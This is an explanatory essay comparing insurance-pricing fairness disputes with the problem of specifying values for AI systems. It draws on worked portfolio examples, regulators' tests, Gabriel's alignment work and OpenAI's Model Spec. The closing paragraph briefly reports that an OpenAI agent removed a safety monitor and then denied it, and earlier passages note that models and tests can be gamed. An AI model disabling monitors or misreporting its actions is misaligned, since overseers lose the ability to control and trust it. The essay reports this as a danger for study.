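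No model was best on every measure. The combined model did well on all of them, but the researchers had chosen it from many candidates by giving accuracy and the first two fairness measures a weight of 30% each and the last measure 10%. Different weights could have led them to choose another model. Small differences in error may not mean much, because the discrimination-free price predicted claims better than the unawareness price, which would be impossible if both used exact expected costs.

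The models also transferred money between different groups in the two portfolios. In the larger portfolio, young women tended to pay more than their expected cost and young men less. In the smaller one, most transfers went from younger to older customers of the same sex.

To look for adverse selection, Boonen and colleagues checked whose prices would fall if an insurer replaced the unawareness price with a fairer one. With traditional regression models, the customers who gained tended to have low claims, which would attract good risks, but with XGBoost they tended to have high claims. The researchers used real claims data but didn't model whether customers would switch insurers.

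Hansen and colleagues ask whether surcharges and rebates can undo the transfers that broad price classes create. Their invented car insurance market has eight risk levels, with benchmark prices from 88 to 116, and three protected groups. When they merged the levels into two classes, a customer's class was less informative about group membership, but the lowest-cost group paid 1.07 above its benchmark on average and the highest-cost group paid 1.12 below.

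Surcharges and rebates that cancelled out overall could bring every group's average price back to its benchmark when the tariff had three or four classes, but not when it had two. The correction moved individual prices further from their benchmarks, slightly with four classes and more with three. Exact correction was also impossible with four classes if the regulator judged the tariff against a population with a different mix of groups.

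In the portfolio, such a correction can badly misprice individual drivers. Suppose the insurer can price only by area but wants each group's premiums to equal its costs. It must charge $333 in area 1 and $867 in area 2. Both groups then have a loss ratio of 1.00, but a group a driver in area 2 pays $267 more than their expected cost, and a group b driver in area 1 pays $267 less.

### From estimated cost to the price customers pay

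A fair cost estimate doesn't guarantee a fair price. Suppose an insurer estimates everyone's cost at $600, then charges $630 to customers who shop around and $720 to those who don't. If one group shops around less, a gap between the groups' average premiums reappears. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* cites earlier work by Fei Huang and Hajime Shimao for this point and argues that auditors should therefore examine final premiums.

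*Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026), by Huang and Shimao, follows the process from estimated claims to final prices, using two French car insurance datasets. They found that equal prices for men and women widened the gap in markups, meaning the amount by which the price exceeds the expected cost. This follows from arithmetic:

gap in average prices = gap in average costs + gap in average markups

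In the portfolio, group b costs $320 more to insure on average. If both groups pay the same price, the average markup must be $320 higher on group a than on group b. This difference measures the conflict between equal prices and calibration.

The size of the welfare effects is less certain. The researchers used real claims but simulated the customers, using other studies' estimates of how people respond to prices, according to slides on an earlier version of the study published by the Actuaries Institute (2024). In a market with one insurer, equal prices for men and women reduced both profits and the benefit to consumers. A ban on price optimization had the same effect in that market, but it helped both men and women when the researchers assumed competition. The published paper also concludes that the effect of such a ban depends on the market.

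In UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang says that a drop in accuracy of less than 1% can cut an insurer's profit by 3% to over 4%, while some consumers gain and others lose. This is a good reason to report effects on customers and profits as well as accuracy. The exact figures depend on the model, since in the 2024 slides a 0.5% drop in accuracy reduced both profit and consumer welfare by 5%.

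*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulated a health insurance market in which a program learned how to regulate insurers. The program raised social welfare by about 11% compared with unregulated competition, and total profits also rose. However, the simulation assumed that low-risk customers respond little to price and high-risk customers respond a lot, which largely rules out the usual problem of low-risk customers leaving. The measure of social welfare also seems to include fairness itself, so part of the improvement follows from the definition.

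Health insurance claims give some support to the worry about uniform prices. *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets* (Geruso, 2017) used them to show that men and women with the same medical risk want different amounts of cover, as do younger and older people. A single price can therefore lead some of them to choose a plan that is inefficient for them. The study did not measure the effects of a ban.

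### Which predictions of harm have held up

The best-supported prediction is that a ban makes some lower-cost customers pay more. Young women in Britain seem to have paid more after 2012, though how much more is uncertain. The evidence that average premiums rose, at least at first, is weaker. British insurers say they have not faced the lasting costs that were predicted.

The evidence doesn't show low-risk customers leaving European car insurance in a spiral, and German annuity buyers didn't respond as the theory predicted. Neither finding rules out smaller losses of cover. Such a spiral is a real danger in voluntary health insurance, where people know much more about their own needs.

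The most serious claim, that a rule leaves the protected group worse off overall, is largely untested for race. The simulations can't settle it because their results depend on which customers leave when prices rise. Regulators could learn more by recording premiums, coverage and claims by group before a ban and for several years afterward, and comparing them with those in a similar market without one.

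## What the dispute shows about specifying values for AI systems

An insurer that wants an accurate and fair pricing model has to decide which kind of fairness it wants and how much accuracy to give up for it. Developers of general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and software agents, face a similar problem when they write down what a system should value, which is part of the wider task researchers call value alignment. They can learn a lot from insurance about choosing a system's instructions, but much less about getting the system to follow them.

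### Choosing what to optimize

Suppose a programmer asks an optimizer to set the portfolio's two area prices so that premiums still add up to 600,000 dollars. Half the drivers live in each area, so the prices must be 600 − t in area 1 and 600 + t in area 2. The average squared gap between price and expected claims is 0.8(200 − t)² + 0.2t², and group b pays 1.2t more than group a on average. A programmer who wants both accurate prices and equal averages could tell the optimizer to minimize

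0.8(200 − t)² + 0.2t² + λ(1.2t)²

where λ (lambda) is the weight on equality. The answer is t = 160/(1 + 1.44λ).

If the weight λ is zero, the prices are 440 and 760 dollars, the unawareness prices. If λ is about 0.42, they are 500 and 700, which happen to be the discrimination-free prices. As λ grows, both prices approach the flat price of 600. The optimizer can find the best prices for any weight, but the claims records are the same in every case, so they can't be used to determine which weight is right.

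The programmer has also decided what counts as unfair. In the rearranged portfolio, where most of group b lives in the cheaper area, no positive weight on equalizing the groups' average prices produces the discrimination-free prices, because removing the proxy effect widens the gap between those averages.

A system could perhaps learn the weight λ from people's behavior, but someone would still have to decide whose behavior to use. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goal that would explain what people do. The program would infer a λ of zero from an insurer that uses the unawareness price and a very large λ from a health plan under pure community rating. Both inferences would describe what the law allowed or required at the time. Gabriel objects that people's choices can be mistaken, so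 a system can't become ethical just by learning from them.

A more intelligent system wouldn't necessarily do better. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains why it doesn't simply tell models to be helpful and safe: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

Fröhlich and Williamson argue in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that insurers faced conflicting definitions of fairness long before computer scientists did. They link solidarity to demographic parity and actuarial fairness to calibration, and they find the impossibility theorems of Kleinberg and colleagues less surprising given the old tension between the two. The comparison is useful but a little loose, because Kleinberg's main theorem concerns separation, not equal average prices. The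 mathematics adds to the history by showing that no better model will remove the conflict while the groups' average claims differ.

### Bans, outcome tests and audits

A simple prohibition, which a developer might prefer to a weight, can leave part of the prohibited factor's influence in place. When an insurer drops group from its model, the price can still reflect part of group's effect through area. At a June 2026 workshop, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz said that machine-learning models will inevitably do this whenever protected status helps to predict claims, according to Huang. "Inevitably" is a bit strong, because it happens only if the remaining factors also reveal something about the attribute. The effect can be small, as it was for credit scores in the FTC's study.

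A ban on information works poorly if training still rewards the results that the information helps to produce. OpenAI seems to have a related worry about its models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, in the October 2026 version, OpenAI tells the model not to get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

Insurers can't build a ban on indirect discrimination into a pricing regression until someone turns "indirect" into a formula. A language model can infer that guessing a customer's race from a ZIP code would defeat the ban's purpose, but it may not act on this. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

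Regulators can instead test the results, but then they have to decide which differences to excuse. The District of Columbia's definition of racial equity left blanks for the measure of difference, the tolerance and the allowed factors. Fröhlich and Williamson offer a way to organize the last of these choices. They would sort the facts about a customer into those for which people should bear the consequences (R), those for which they should not (N), and others on which the designer withholds judgment. The price must then satisfy

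P ⟂ N | R

which means that among people who are alike on R, the price is statistically independent of N. This is the strong form of conditional demographic parity, with R as the list of allowed factors.

Suppose the designer puts group in N for the portfolio. If the designer also puts area in R, the unawareness price passes. If the designer instead withholds judgment on area and leaves R empty, an insurer that prices only by area must charge everyone 600 dollars. Withholding judgment on area therefore has the same effect as forbidding it, so the third category is less neutral than it sounds.

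Fröhlich and Williamson think the sorting should depend largely on what people control, but they argue that control is itself partly a moral question. A homeowner can lower an earthquake premium by moving away, but moving would take most of what some families have, so whether they "can" move depends on how much we may reasonably ask of them.

Their example of smoking is less convincing. They argue that life insurers took so long to charge smokers higher premiums because smoking was socially acceptable, while Barry and Charpentier emphasize the dispute over whether smoking caused early deaths. If the second explanation is right, insurers may have been waiting for better evidence rather than a change in moral attitudes.

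The tolerance matters as much as the list. The proxy test in the Illinois audit flagged 16 of the 34 insurers at a 10% threshold but would have flagged all 34 at 5%. Still, a written list and a number are easier to argue about than a developer's private idea of fairness. OpenAI reports that "real consensus is often possible" once its staff write down the tradeoffs precisely. In the District, precise proposals revealed some common ground between Legal Aid DC and the actuaries but did not bring consensus.

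A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. The unawareness price would have passed the test in Colorado's draft despite its proxy effect. An insurer could also design a model to pass a test. Huang describes a result by the statistician Giles Hooker about partial dependence plots, charts that show how a model's average prediction changes as an analyst varies one factor. To draw such a chart for age, the analyst may have to calculate the model's price for a 20-year-old with 40 years of driving experience. No such customer exists, so an insurer could set absurd prices for impossible customers until the chart showed little effect of age, without changing what any real customer pays.

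Tests of general-purpose models face a similar difficulty. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with a small number of representative examples for as many of its statements as possible. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the October Spec have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several principles support the same response. A model could get these examples right without learning which principle should take priority when they conflict. For the same reason, a regulator checking whether an insurer has removed a proxy effect must look at a case where removing it changes the price.

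### Who should choose the values

If experts can't derive the right weight from data, someone needs the authority to choose it. Gabriel starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold different moral views and often can't persuade one another. On this view, the task is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their disagreement, without first proving which moral theory is true. Such work is often called pluralistic alignment. Gabriel considers three approaches, which can also be applied to the portfolio.

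The first approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they have different reasons for accepting them. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. This approach gives good support for a ban on charging people more because of their race, but little help in deciding whether prices may depend on area or marital status. Shared words can also hide disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on principles including "justice and fairness" but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Some people think fairness concerns only the process, while others also care about who gains and who loses. People in insurance have disagreed in much the same way about what "unfairly discriminatory" means.

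Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing the rules people would pick if they didn't know their own position in society. In the portfolio, the average premium is 600 dollars under all four tariffs, so someone equally likely to be any of the drivers would compare only the spread. Premiums range from 400 to 800 dollars under the best-estimate price, from 440 to 760 under the unawareness price and from 500 to 700 under the discrimination-free price. A cautious person would choose the flat price, under which everyone pays 600.

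That answer assumes that everyone stays insured and drives equally carefully whatever the price. It also assumes that the veil is fair. Someone who thinks low-risk drivers are entitled to lower premiums can object that the veil hides the low risk that entitles them to those premiums. The thought experiment clarifies the case for solidarity but won't persuade everyone.

Gabriel's last approach is to combine people's views, for example by voting. If each driver votes for the tariff that gives them the lower premium and abstains when the premiums are equal, every vote between two of the four tariffs ends in a tie. The best-estimate price ties with the flat price by 400 votes to 400, and the other five contests end 500 to 500. Adding one driver to group a could decide several of these contests, but that would not be a good reason to call the winning tariff fair. Real voters may consider more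 than their own premium, and Gabriel also discusses a democratic version in which people deliberate about general principles. California's Proposition 103 was a real vote of roughly this kind.

More recently, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three methods that AI companies use: crowdsourcing, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written set of principles. They argue that none gives controversial moral outputs enough justification or political legitimacy, according to *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), a summary from their research group, MINT. Insurance supports the point about legitimacy. California's insurers must obey the ban on pricing by age even if they think it is mistaken, because the state has the authority to impose it. An AI company has no such authority over the public, although its customers can usually choose another product.

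In a 2025 article listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling understand alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They argue that telling a system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance. According to the AI & Humanity Lab's talk abstract *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a fair procedure should also respect claims in proportion to their strength.

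In insurance, much of the disagreement is about how strong each claim is. A driver in group A has a claim not to pay for other people's accidents, and a driver in group B has a claim not to pay for roads the city neglected. A rule that satisfies claims in proportion to their strength is useful only after someone has compared the strength of these two.

### Insurance law and model specifications

Insurance law combines fixed bans, general standards and review by regulators and courts, rather than relying on a single definition of fairness. Barry and Charpentier report an early general standard from 1909, when the Kansas insurance regulator described a rate as not unfairly discriminatory if it treated similar people in the same way. Later regulators have continued to argue about who counts as similar.

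OpenAI's Model Spec has a comparable structure.

| | US insurance law | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Bans on certain rating factors, which vary by state | Hard rules that users and developers can't override |
| General standards | Rates must not be unfairly discriminatory | Five broad values |
| Room for choice | Insurers choose among permitted factors | Users and developers can change the defaults |
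| Unforeseen cases | Regulators and courts interpret the law | The model uses judgment, guided by the Spec and its examples |
| Review | Rate filings, examinations and lawsuits | OpenAI's tests, internal review and public feedback |

The five values OpenAI introduced on October 29, 2026, are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the October changes are probably more a shift of emphasis than a new approach.

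Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict. Suppose an insurer asks an AI agent to build "a fair pricing model" from its portfolio data. The agent could follow the law as literally as possible and delete the column for group, or it could privately decide that fairness means equal averages. The October Spec warns against both purely literal obedience and substituting the model's own judgment for the user's. An agent that followed the Spec would presumably show the insurer the different tariffs, explain who pays more under each, and ask the insurer to choose.

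This would be clearly better than choosing silently, but the insurer would still decide without the drivers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The drivers' interests therefore count, but the word doesn't determine how much they should weigh against the insurer's wishes. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that most technical work on alignment concerns a scenario with one person and one AI agent. They call for more attention to "social value alignment", which involves many people with different perspectives.

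Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more emphasis on giving reasons. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that explains what the company intends for the model and why. The argument over marital status in California shows why reasons can help. New evidence about married drivers could undermine a ban based on risk but not one based on control, even if both had the same wording.

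OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law. The comparison is helpful, but a court that interprets insurance law is independent of the insurer, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec, trains the models, runs many of the tests and decides on revisions. It publishes the document and invites criticism, but a user who thinks a model has applied it wrongly can't appeal to a judge.

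Independent review doesn't guarantee much if it is hurried. Huang reports that the health insurer Cigna used a system that produced more than 300,000 claim denials in two months, and that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### Is specification really the problem?

One could reply that people in the insurance dispute disagree mainly about facts. If mileage explained the whole difference between groups a and b, an insurer could charge for mileage, and several of the fairness definitions would no longer conflict. Philip Barlow's office in the District of Columbia became less certain about banning credit scores after it saw the claims data. Better evidence can change people's minds, so not every argument about fairness is a clash of values.

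Evidence sometimes clarifies a disagreement without settling it. Barry and Charpentier describe research by the sociologist Barbara Kiviat on public hearings about credit-based insurance scores. Insurers argued that good credit reflected careful behavior. Consumer representatives argued that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have one, and that the underlying cause was a customer's economic position. Policymakers were less willing to let insurers charge people more for low earnings than for carelessness. The cause mattered to them because they already had a view about what people deserve to pay for.

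Another reply is that the dispute is about distribution, which governments should handle outside the pricing model. Schreiber (2021), writing as chief executive of the insurer Lemonade, argues that AI can help insurers treat customers equally but can't ensure equity. Schreiber proposes that governments use solidarity taxes and rebates to correct the unequal results of accurate prices. In the portfolio, a government could take 200 dollars from each group a driver in area 1 and give 200 dollars to each group b driver in area 2. Combined with best-estimate premiums, these transfers would leave everyone paying 600 dollars, and the insurer's model would only need to predict costs.

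An insurer has an obvious interest in this division of labor, but it is sensible in principle, because not every value a society holds has to go into every AI system. However, someone still has to decide who receives the rebates, and if the government never creates the scheme, accurate prices will burden the same people as before. Best-estimate prices would also require the insurer to use group membership, so an insurer banned from using it would have to start from less accurate prices.

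Insurance is unusually easy to measure because insurers can compare prices with later claims in the same currency, while nobody has a similar record of whether a chatbot's advice was kind. This could mean that values are even harder to specify for a chatbot. It could also mean that conflicts between definitions of fairness matter less there, because people who ask for a fair summary of an argument don't expect mathematical equality. The second point has some merit, but vague wording doesn't remove a conflict when an AI system distributes something valuable, just as an insurer that promises only to "treat both groups fairly" still has to decide what each group pays.

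Encouragingly, public institutions do settle these questions. Voters passed Proposition 103, Congress limited the factors that health insurers may use, and Europe's top court ended an exemption for pricing by sex. None of these decisions required everyone to accept the same theory of fairness. This fits Gabriel's search for a fair procedure rather than universal moral agreement.

Such settlements can be temporary. California has reversed itself once on marital status and may do so again. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes fairness in insurance as changing with history, culture and technology. Written values for AI systems will probably need similar revision, and OpenAI lists the ability to revise its Spec as one of its three criteria for success.

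### Where the analogy with general-purpose AI breaks down

The comparison with insurance works best when an AI system decides who gets a loan, a job interview or medical care, because its designers must also choose which differences between people can justify different treatment. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems in important social roles should meet a standard of public justification and that designers should pay particular attention to the worst-off. Insurance regulators already ask for a version of public justification when they require insurers to explain their rating factors.

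Listing the allowed factors works less well for an assistant or agent that can do many kinds of things. A pricing model produces a number, so a regulator can list the factors that may affect it. Gabriel and Ghazavi point out that we can ask whether an advanced AI system is compassionate, which concerns how it would behave across many circumstances. No list of allowed factors could capture that. This is a good reason for developers to rely more on general values and judgment than insurance regulators do, even though judgment is harder to check.

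General-purpose systems also have an advantage because, unlike a regression, they can interpret instructions, ask questions and warn a user about consequences.

AI agents also pose a danger that insurance can't illustrate. An insurer may design a pricing model to pass an audit, but the model itself doesn't act against the auditor. Constantin reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Better definitions of fairness wouldn't have prevented that. Developers also need ways to find out what an agent has done and to stop it, and they can learn little about either from a century of arguments over insurance premiums.
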